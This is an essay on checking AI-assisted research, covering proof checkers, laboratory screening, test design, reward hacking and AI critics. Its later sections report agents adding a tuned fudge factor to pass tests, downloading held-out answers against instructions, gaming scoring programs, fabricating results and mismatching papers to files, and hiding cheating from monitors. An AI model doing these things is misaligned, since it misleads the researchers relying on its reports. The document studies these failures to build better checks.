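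The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the last expression had 32 terms. As OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes, GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for a restricted range of momenta, spotted a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons n. An internal OpenAI model then proved it in about 12 hours. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

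A(1…n) = ½ⁿ⁻² × the product, for m = 2 to n − 1, of [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)]

Each s is the sign (+1 or −1) of a bracket that combines two momenta, and "2…m" means the sum of momenta 2 to m. Each factor, multiplied by its share of the 1/2s, equals −1, 0 or 1, and so does the whole amplitude.

One check was Weinberg's soft theorem, which requires that as the energy of gluon n goes to zero, the amplitude becomes ½[s(n−1, n) + s(n, 1)] times the amplitude for the other n − 1 gluons. The last factor in the product is s(n−1, n) + s(1, 2…n−1). The momenta sum to zero, so momenta 2 to n−1 add up to the negative of momentum 1 plus momentum n. The bracket of a momentum with itself is zero, and swapping the two entries flips the sign, so s(1, 2…n−1) equals s(n, 1). The last factor is therefore the one the theorem requires, and the remaining factors are the formula for n − 1 gluons.

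The team also checked several identities that relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. These can catch errors, but they can't establish the formula, because all of them, including the soft theorem, would also hold if every amplitude were zero, which is what physicists had presumed. The hand-computed cases can't establish it either, because GPT-5.2 Pro derived the pattern from them.

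The decisive check was the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer and is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams. The recursion has a fixed starting point, so zero cannot satisfy it, and it applies to any number of particles. The physicists confirmed by hand that the formula solves the recursion. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), they spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations and writing the paper.

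The formula holds only for the restricted momenta, and the checks compare theory with theory. They also assume that the team adapted the recursion correctly to this unusual case. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) has since obtained the four-gluon amplitude by a different route, starting from a calculation in curved space. That supports the claim that the amplitude is nonzero, but gives little support to the general formula, because four gluons was one of the cases done by hand.

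Ordinary data files also contain identities to test against, such as recorded totals. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to read a chemistry instrument's files in an undocumented format. Before analysing the data, it confirmed that its decoding reproduced the instrument's recorded totals for all 2,664 scans. This check rules out most decoding errors, but correctly decoded numbers can still be misinterpreted.

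### Proof checkers

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

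On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, using four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

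| Question | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with the Mathlib definition |
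| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it |

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it contained no extra assumptions. An independent kernel written in Rust accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, but the kernels determined whether the proof passed. He published the files and commands so that others could repeat the checks.

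Checking a proof with several checkers is useful because Lean has had bugs, including one in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language.

No kernel can answer the first question in the table. People have to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis this was a short definition that already existed: every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. (Lean functions need a value everywhere, so the definition also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is infinite.)

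Models often make errors when they write the formal statement themselves. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) tested Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. In most of the other cases, it had correctly proved a different theorem.

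A mismatch can also arise because the formal work is incomplete. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to a passage of Buzzard's post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

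The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, does not follow the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. If the Lean proof is correct, the theorem holds, but the written argument still needs its own check.

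The simplest safeguard is for people to settle the formal statement before the model starts. For example, Epoch AI states each conjecture in a benchmark of open conjectures in Lean, and the model must prove either the conjecture or its negation.

### Laboratory measurement

Anthropic had Claude design minibinders, small proteins that bind to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Claude used existing specialist models to generate candidates, then screened the candidates by computer for likely binders. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Most of the targets were well studied, so Anthropic added two recent ones to reduce the chance that Claude was drawing on published successes.

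Claude produced at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs bound. The share of designs that bound was 22.6% when Claude Opus 4.8 worked on all its targets in one session, 26.7% when Claude Mythos Preview did the same, and 35.1% when Mythos Preview took one target at a time. The typical rate in the field is 10% to 15%.

These are very good results by the standards of protein design, yet only 354 of the 1,320 designs that passed Claude's own screening succeeded, a precision of about 0.27. The screening's recall is unknown because the laboratories didn't test the designs that Claude rejected.

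Claude succeeded on 14 targets despite so many failed designs because it submitted about 30 designs per target in each set-up. If each design had a 10% chance of binding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit in 30 would be 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%. A laboratory can therefore be fairly confident that a batch contains a binder without knowing which design it is.

Even that confidence may not carry over to a new target, because success rates for single targets ranged from 0% to 90%. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to grip, was confirmed to bind. At the average success rate, 90 failures in a row would be practically impossible, so this target is clearly harder than most. Mythos Preview, the better model overall, found no binders for TNFα, an important drug target, while Opus 4.8 found some, and Anthropic does not know why.

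For now, a computer-screened design is a candidate for measurement, and a write-up should not call it a binder. A second model's review would probably add little if it relied on the same prediction tools that Claude had already used to select the designs.

The headline result also depends on what counts as success. Claude's binders reached high affinity, which Anthropic defines as a dissociation constant below 10 nanomolar (lower means tighter), for at least six targets. The three binders for a protein called BBF-14 were far weaker but still counted. Anthropic also tested a sixteenth target but excluded it because the protein clumped and stuck to things indiscriminately, which made the data inconclusive. Excluding it was reasonable, but an exclusion is more convincing when the rule for it is set before the data arrive.

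Binding in a laboratory test is only an early step towards a drug. Anthropic plans further measurements to confirm the hit rates and affinities.

### Turning a claim into a test

A test needs a quantity, a reference, a tolerance, a range of conditions and a result that counts as failure. The table lists these for the cosmology solver and for the ecologist's claim that shade cools a stream by 0.9 °C. The solver column is based on Mishra-Sharma's target of 0.1% across the parameter range, and the other details are invented.

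| | Cosmology solver | River study |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Each CMB power spectrum at each angular scale | Difference in average July water temperature between an open and a shaded site at the same altitude, with similar stretches upstream |
| Reference | CLASS with fixed settings | Sensors at 20 new pairs of sites, with readings hidden from the worker |
| Tolerance | 0.1% of the CLASS value, or of the spectrum's peak where the value is close to zero | Average difference within 0.4 °C of the claimed 0.9 °C |
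| Conditions | 200 parameter sets across the supported range, 100 of them hidden | Streams between 200 and 800 metres |
| Failure | Any spectrum outside the tolerance at any hidden set | An average below 0.5 °C or above 1.3 °C |

**The choice of test starts with the quantity in the claim.** The ecologist used her 12 reserved sites to test the model's predictions, but her claim was about the effect of shade. The new test compares sites at the same altitude, so it measures that effect much more directly.

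**A test should use a reference that the worker did not produce.** If the claim came out of the work itself, as the 0.9 °C value did, the test should be written before anyone collects or looks at the new data.

**The tolerance should reflect known variation.** For the solver, this is the typical disagreement between CLASS and CAMB. For the river, suppose the difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.9 °C. The average of 20 pairs then has a standard error of 0.9/√20 ≈ 0.2 °C, so a tolerance of 0.4 °C is about two standard errors. If the true effect is 0.9 °C, the claim fails by chance about one time in 20. If shade has no effect, the claim passes less than one time in 100, and if the true effect is 2.1 °C, the first regression's estimate, it almost never passes. If the tolerance is too wide to separate such rival answers, the ecologist needs more sites.

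Tests should cover the full range of conditions in the claim, including the extremes and any special cases where a term vanishes. A test at one parameter set supports a claim only about that set. If testing the full range would take too many resources, the claim should be narrower.

**A test should specify how many failures are too many**, because averages can hide serious errors. In *EarthVerse*, the best system got 84.65% of the required answer parts right on average, but no system got at least 95% of the parts right on more than 34.81% of tasks. If a conclusion depends on every part, one failure should be enough to reject it.

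A written test should also state what counts as inconclusive. The ecologist might require readings from at least 15 pairs before she draws a conclusion. In the Riemann checks, two older checkers stopped because they did not support one construction in the proof, and Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection.

The last step is to try the test on answers whose quality is already known. CAMB should pass the solver test or come close. If it fails badly, the tolerance is too tight or the two programs have different settings. A copy of CLASS with one physical constant deliberately changed should fail. If that copy passes, the test needs fixing before the worker starts.

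## How work can pass its tests and still be wrong

A test may reject a deliberately damaged copy of the reference and still accept work that is wrong in a way nobody tested. *Physics Is All You Need* (Nguyen, 2026) describes in detail how this happens. Nguyen, a physicist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, while it wrote a program called CLAX-PT over 12 working days and 57 sessions.

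CLAX-PT builds on Mishra-Sharma's CLASS-based solver and predicts how galaxies cluster. It outputs nine power spectra, curves that give the strength of the clustering at each scale. The tests compared its output with that of CLASS-PT, an established C program. The finished code is about 2,100 lines long and agrees with CLASS-PT to roughly 1%.

Nguyen set the work up carefully, with tests against CLASS-PT in place before the agent wrote any code. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent kept a shared log of what had worked and failed. One written rule banned fudge factors, meaning corrections tuned only to make a test pass, and another required tests at several sets of cosmological parameters.

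Nguyen logged 15 issues. The agent solved ten alone, such as a matrix stored by columns when the code read it by rows, and a grid spaced linearly instead of logarithmically. In each case the oracle showed a clear mismatch, and the agent compared intermediate quantities until it found the faulty step. Nguyen sped up work on two more by noticing that a result was the wrong size, which comparing the curves' shapes had not revealed. The last three needed a physicist's judgment.

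### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

After about 24 sessions, three of the nine spectra matched the oracle to within 1%. The other six, which describe how clustering changes with direction, were off by 8% to 86%. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion also affects the redshift, so a map of galaxies is distorted along the line of sight but not across it.

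Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, which appears as small wiggles in the spectrum. Large-scale motions of matter blur the wiggles. The theory models this with a damping factor, e^(−Σ²k²), where k is larger for smaller scales and Σ sets the amount of blurring. In a redshift map, the blurring is stronger along the line of sight. Nguyen's formula for Σ² gives σ² across the line of sight and (1 + f)²σ² along it, where f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows. If f is 0.7, Σ² is almost three times as large along the line of sight as across it.

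The agent's design averaged over direction first and then applied a single damping factor to the result, which is valid only if the damping is the same in every direction. A simplified case shows why tuning the factor could not fix the error. Suppose the damping is e^(−k²) across the line of sight and e^(−3k²) along it, and the code needs the average of the two. A single factor e^(−ck²) matches that average only if c is 1.95 at k² = 0.1 and 1.57 at k² = 1. No constant works for both, so any change that improves one part of the curve makes another part worse.

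This error was structural, so none of the agent's attempts over 33 sessions could have worked. It adjusted coefficients, added angular terms and compared its matrices with the reference source one element at a time. Each fix improved one spectrum and made another worse. The shared log did not help, because the agent never repeated an attempt.

Nguyen first gave the agent a general hint that its architecture might be wrong and asked it to reconsider. The agent reaffirmed the design and went back to the coefficients. Then Nguyen named the missing physics, direction-dependent damping. The agent had found a second branch that included this effect when it mapped the CLASS-PT source in its first sessions, and it now identified that branch as the relevant one. In a single session it rewrote the code to calculate the spectrum at a series of angles and average the results numerically. The errors fell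 to about 2% or less, and four of the six spectra passed immediately.

The tests failed throughout on this issue, so Nguyen's statement that all three hard issues evaded the oracle isn't quite right here. The failures showed that something was wrong, but not whether the fault was in a coefficient or in the design. Their pattern was more informative. If every fix to one output damages another, the supervisor should suspect the design. Nguyen suggests calling in a person after 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement.

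### A correction that passed every test

Two spectra were still off by 1% to 2%. The agent traced the error to the simplest part of the calculation, where the wiggles are multiplied by e^(−Σ²k²)(1 + Σ²k²). It put an adjustable factor, α, on the correction in brackets, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1% of the oracle. The test suite passed, and the agent committed the change.

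CLASS-PT has no parameter like α, and no derivation produces one or its value of 0.27. The theory's own free parameters each represent a known physical effect, whereas α only compensated for this part of the code still applying the same damping in every direction. The agent treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula, so it did not flag it as a fudge factor.

Nguyen asked whether the tuned number α came from the derivation or from the CLASS-PT source, and the agent confirmed that it came from neither. When α was set to 0, errors in the spectra that ignore direction rose above 1%. The proper fix was three lines of code that moved this part of the calculation into the loop over angles. All nine spectra then passed without any tuned number, 50 minutes after the agent had introduced α.

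Setting α to 0 would not have been enough by itself, because the errors would also rise if someone set a sound quantity, such as the growth rate f, to zero. The probe finds the numbers on which a pass depends, and someone then has to ask where each one comes from. An acceptable answer would be a derivation, a measurement or a line in the reference code. Nguyen recommends running the boundary values automatically before each commit and asking about a parameter's origin whenever the agent introduces one. Asking takes little effort, since the agent answered correctly once asked.

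Testing under varied conditions is the other defence against a number tuned to one test point. Nguyen argues that α = 0.27 would give wrong predictions in any other cosmology, because the agent had fitted it in one. That is very likely, but the paper reports no error for α = 0.27 at a second set of parameters. It also describes a rule of testing at several parameter sets as active from the start of the project, yet those tests are not what caught α. A supervisor who relies on such a rule should confirm that the tests used to accept or reject a commit include the extra parameter sets.

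### How much one case can support

The case involves one kind of agent, one physicist and one branch of cosmology. The development log recorded each fix but not who proposed it, so Nguyen assigned credit partly from memory and cross-checked it against the agent's review of its session logs. A second reconstruction from the same log agreed on the type of all 15 issues and on the level of human help for 12.

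The count of ten issues that the agent solved alone is also a little high. The paper's issue list labels 11 entries autonomous, but in one of them the agent introduced α, and in another it only changed how a test measured error near zero. The agent therefore fixed nine bugs in the code without help. Nguyen says the total could reasonably be 13 or 14 instead of 15.

Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the case doesn't show how often a supervisor's hunch would mislead an agent that was making progress. Nguyen concludes that the supervision rules mattered more than the model's capability, but nobody ran the project with a different model or without the rules. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that both failures happened in a project with a good oracle, tests written in advance and an explicit ban on what the agent did.

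### Plausible numbers from code that runs

*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent, on 18 astrophysics tasks. Fourteen required calculations with CAMB, the standard alternative to the solver CLASS. A run counted as complete if its output file had at least two columns of numbers and covered 95% of the reference's range and number of points. This check catches crashes, but a wrong curve that meets these requirements also passes.

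The real score multiplied two measures, one for whether the agent had given CAMB the right inputs and one for how closely the output matched the reference. CMBAgent averaged 0.85 with access to the CAMB documentation and close to zero without it. Silent errors were the main type of failure. Rawat and Flek separately flagged curves with the right shape but the wrong height, which usually means a missing unit conversion or normalisation. Nguyen had to spot such errors by eye in CLAX-PT. A test that compares absolute values as well as shapes would catch them.

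The other four tasks had no reference output, and two of them could not be fully answered from the data. In one, the agent had to estimate the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, from the brightness of supernovae. The data give only relative distances, because nobody can tell a bright supernova far away from a fainter one nearby without an independent measure of distance. A Hubble constant of 73 fits the data exactly as well as 70 if all the supernovae are intrinsically 0.09 magnitudes fainter, so any confident estimate depends on an assumption.

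Agreement with published values is a poor test here, since an agent could return a remembered value and get full marks. Rawat and Flek therefore also assessed whether the agent reported the problem. They found that in these four tasks the system often produced physically inconsistent results without flagging them. A simple countermeasure is to repeat the analysis with a different starting assumption, such as another range of allowed values. If the estimate changes, the data did not determine it.

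The study's plain-model baseline was GPT-4o-mini, which is very old by now, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current agents make these mistakes. The supernova problem, however, is in the data, so a better model can report it but not fix it.

### Test answers that leak into the work

Reserved data lose their value if the worker can find them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information that the task's designers meant to withhold.

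Queen and colleagues found that two systems had obtained test answers during their comparison of research agents on protein mutations. The measurements come from ProteinGym, a public benchmark, so the answers are online. Kosmos, an autonomous research system that they used as a baseline, retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet during its run, and they excluded it from the ranking. Their own DiscoveryAgent had also downloaded held-out test data, although they had told it not to. A high score alone can't show whether a system predicted the answers or looked them up. An audit agent discovered DiscoveryAgent's leak by tracing some cached predictions to the download. The team then blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the system files and re-ran the affected rounds. Later audits found no further access.

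The instruction had failed, so the block had to be technical. A list of forbidden addresses is a fairly weak block because it covers only known copies. It is safer to cut off the network while the worker builds and tests its model, and to allow web access only in a separate stage for reading literature. The hidden data should also be stored where the worker's account can't access them.

Even a complete block cannot remove answers that were in the model's training data. Data collected after training avoid this problem, which is another reason for the ecologist to place new sensors instead of using published river temperatures.

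### Scores that agents exploit

Agents can also get a high score without access to the answers by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) documents four incidents in a system that ran in October. In each round, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents tried to improve on the best solution so far, and a program scored the attempts.

| Task | Weakness in the scoring | What the agents submitted | Repair |
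|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest neural network that adds two 10-digit numbers | Constants in the code did not count as parameters | A "one-parameter" network with four weights rewritten as constants | Count constants that act as weights |
| Larger quantum code on seven qubits | Partial credit for solutions far from valid | An unconfirmed code that outscored the confirmed one | Partial credit only very close to a valid solution |
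| New planets in measurements of star brightness | No physical limits on a claim | Dips in brightness of 500% to 1,200% | Physical limits and tests for instrument faults |
| The same planet search, after that repair | No cap on claims based on one or two dips | 240 claims with one dip and 39 with two | At least three dips, with a cap on the rest |

A planet can't dim a star's light by more than 100%. An astronomer would therefore have rejected the third set of claims at a glance, but the program had no limit on the size of a dip.

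Selecting results by score also makes gaming a bigger problem. Of the 104 runs Ganesan counted, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, and eight of those 39 owed some or all of their gain to scoring flaws that Ganesan later repaired. Those eight were 8% of all runs but 21% of the apparent improvements, so a supervisor who looks only at the best-scoring results will see flawed ones more often than the overall rate suggests.

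Ganesan credits two defences: hidden data that no agent could read, and trials of the scoring program on known cases. After several revisions, the planet referee accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one catalogue (a recall of 0.78), 30 of 49 known planets from another (0.61), and none of 80 random fake claims. The fakes are a weaker check than they appear, because an agent searching for loopholes does not submit random claims.

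Another fault in the same system would have given better solutions lower scores. An agent set up the task of finding a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 31 numbers in order. The record is 180 comparisons. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The automatic validation, an adversarial audit and an independent check all missed the error. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, but the system would have treated one as a worse result and left it out of the report. The remedy is to score several known solutions of different quality and check that they rank in the right order.

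How often agents game a score depends on the model and the test. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company that works for AI laboratories but funds its public evaluations itself, published rates in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates were much higher on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, and the next-best model was at 39%. Neither set of rates predicts the rate in a particular laboratory's workflow.

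Low rates of cheating also add up. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be very close to 0%, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If a project contained 50 independent opportunities, a model that cheats 4.1% of the time would have an 88% chance of cheating at least once, and a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would still have a 33% chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model behind Ganesan's four incidents, is in the group with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test.

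Reading the worker's notes is an easy way to catch some of this. In two of Ganesan's four incidents, the agents described the exploit in their reports before he had seen it in the scores. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby metadata. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that the models' written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. The other 28% would need a different check. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, warns that training may inadvertently teach models to hide cheating from monitors.

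### When the reference is wrong

A test that relies on a wrong reference value can fail correct work and pass work that reproduces the mistake. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, used a model to predict boiling points. Its predictions repeatedly differed from the values in a widely used database that goes back more than 75 years. Pios first assumed that the model was wrong, then read the original literature and found that the errors were in the database. Some of the inaccurate values came from measurements about a century old that later reference works had copied.

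Because of such copying, two databases that agree may count as only one source. A second source has to come from a different measurement, or at least be the original publication.

Researchers have found errors this way for years. In *Materials data validation and imputation with an artificial neural network* (2018), a neural network flagged melting temperatures that differed sharply from its predictions, and primary sources confirmed that the entries were wrong:

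| Alloy | Database | Network's prediction | Primary source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrought iron | 1,973 K | 1,760 K | 1,808 K |
| Nickel alloy INCOLOY840 | 1,419 K | 1,661 K | 1,724–1,784 K |
| Titanium alloy (α-β) | 1,593 K | 1,878 K | 1,866 K |

The network's predictions correctly flagged all three entries as wrong, but its own value for the nickel alloy was at least 63 K too low. The prediction was therefore useful as a reason to look up the original, but not as a substitute for it.

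Deleting every data point that conflicts with a model's predictions would make almost any model look accurate. *Predicting physical properties of alkanes with neural networks* (2019) avoided this by tracing suspicious flash points, the temperatures at which a substance can catch fire, to their original sources before removing them. The entries for alkanes with 20 to 26 carbon atoms proved to be wrong, and they also broke the known pattern that hydrocarbon flash points rise linearly with boiling points. This method finds only the errors that conflict with the model's predictions, so someone should also trace a random sample of the entries that match them.

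The reference that a result is checked against can also be out of date. In the Infinity Machine's first fully autonomous run, an agent looked for a larger set of 16-bit words that stay distinguishable after any two bits are deleted. It took the record to be a set of 215 words, from a 2026 paper. A second agent searched public leaderboards and found a set of 223. Ganesan writes that without that search, the system would have reported a rediscovered public solution as a new record.

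### Passing code that maintainers would reject

Software tests usually check what a program does but not whether anyone could maintain it. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers whether they would accept code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's projects, including scikit-learn, which many scientists use for machine learning. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one.

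Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for style or not following the project's standards, but others for breaking other code or not solving the original problem.

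On this benchmark, a failed test was strong evidence against the code and much more reliable than a pass. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution for only one problem. A pass mostly showed that the code was worth a maintainer's review.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in security. In 1,030 runs, the researchers confirmed 170 cases of code that passed its functional tests but had a security flaw. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the program passed. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, so the rate is out of date, but tests limited to ordinary inputs have the same weakness with any model. In research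 code, the equivalent of a harmful input might be a missing reading, a duplicate site or a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit.

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their code after comments. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. A laboratory that plans to reuse an agent's code can run the whole project's tests, have a maintainer read the changes, and send the comments back to the agent for revision before merging the code.

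## What the AI critic must be given to inspect

A critic can look for faults that no test covers, but only in the material it has. In the river study, the critic noticed the eight missing sites because it could read the worker's log. If it had been given only the draft, it would have seen a sentence about 60 sites and had no reason to doubt it.

An AI critic can have roughly three levels of access. It may see only the write-up, have the code, data and logs too, or also be able to run the code. Anthropic's reviewer in Claude Science has the middle level, since it reads the execution record but does not re-run analyses.

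*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) made an early case for inspecting the research record. It tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, and found that misconduct was much easier to detect with logs and code than from the final paper alone. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the agents invented results when experiments went badly. They also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Both systems are now old, but their selective reporting still shows why a critic needs the logs as well as the code.

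Suppose a method's accuracy varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. If the paper reports only that run, the code really did produce the reported number. A critic who reruns the code once will probably get a lower number, but that could be bad luck. The critic needs the log to see the other nine runs.

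### Polished papers and the files behind them

For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents wrote 117 computer-science papers in a set-up called ResearchArena. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on K2.5. Each agent produced three papers in each of 13 fields, doing everything from choosing the idea to writing the paper.

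Each paper then went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, read only the manuscript and scored it from 0 to 10 on the scale used by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The three coding agents also reviewed every paper, with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers checked each paper against its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
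|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Drop | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Papers that do not match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Claude Code scored 0.52 points higher than Codex when only the manuscripts were assessed, but only 0.09 points higher when the files were inspected too. Codex usually reported its work accurately, but it often did too little and called the result a pilot study. Claude Code wrote longer papers with more figures and tables, and almost a third of them did not match their files.

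The guidelines for all three agents forbade invented results and required every number to match the results file. Kimi Code broke these rules in most of its papers, some of which reported baselines it had never run. A rule in the worker's instructions therefore can't replace a critic that can open the results file.

The two AI reviews also disagreed about which papers were better. The manuscript-only reviewer scored Codex's papers 0.61 points higher in fields that need graphics processors than in other fields, but the reviewer that could also inspect the files scored them 0.03 points lower. Kimi Code's papers in those fields scored 0.20 points higher in the manuscript-only review and 0.50 points lower in the review with files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write better-looking papers in these fields because they are well established, but that the experiments are harder to run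 correctly.

The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at telling good human-written papers from weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues gave it 200 ICLR 2025 submissions, half of them accepted. Its scores averaged 5.59 for the accepted papers and 5.34 for the rejected ones, a gap of 0.25 points. The conference's human reviewers averaged 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. If the AI scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

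That comparison favors the humans, because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. Missing files can't fully explain the AI critic's weakness. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* points out that human reviewers do not re-run calculations in practice, so they too judge mostly from the text.

The drops of 0.42 to 0.86 points also don't isolate the effect of file access, because the two AI reviews used different reviewers, instructions and scoring rules. For example, the reviewers with file access could give only even scores, and their guidelines set the acceptance threshold at 8. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference, but they had read all the AI reviews before deciding. The mismatch rates are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a number in a paper matches a results file.

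### The same auditor with and without the record

Queen and colleagues isolated the effect of access much better. They took three systems that had each built a program to classify variable stars: their own DiscoveryAgent and two of its baselines, Kosmos and the looping coding agent. They extracted 50 claims from each system's work and altered 25 of them so that the results looked better than they were. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. They left the record of the work intact, so it always contained the true results.

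An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol reached an F1 of 0.965 when it had DiscoveryAgent's research trace, but 0.268 when it had only the report. The higher score is about what an auditor would get if it found 24 of the 25 false claims and raised one false alarm.

Half the claims were false, so tossing a coin for each one would score about 0.5. The auditor scored lower because it flagged so few claims. If at least half of its flags were right, it found only four or five of the 25 false claims. An inflated number in a coherent report usually looks as plausible as the true one, so when a critic that has only the report finds no problems, that is very weak evidence that there are none.

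The auditor also did worse on the traces of the other two systems, even though it had them in full. DiscoveryAgent stores each step with its own report and a snapshot of the code, and summarises the findings after every round. Kosmos left 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files. The coding agent left a single working folder in which logs, code, data and figures had piled up. The misses show what this does to a search for evidence:

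| System | Altered claim | Audits that caught it | Where the truth was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Coverage in one colour band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a second file that the dataset summary pointed to |
| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare classes lowered from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In notebook output, outside the main results table |
| Coding agent | Inflated F1 values for rare classes | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed figures from different model versions |
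| Coding agent | Deleted warning that the same validation data had served to choose the model and to evaluate it | 0 of 3 | Across the records of separate experiments |

An auditor that searches for a number may stop at the first plausible match, and in a messy folder that match may come from an old version of the model. The deleted warning was even harder to catch because the report no longer contained a statement to look up. The auditor had to work out from several experiments what the report should have disclosed.

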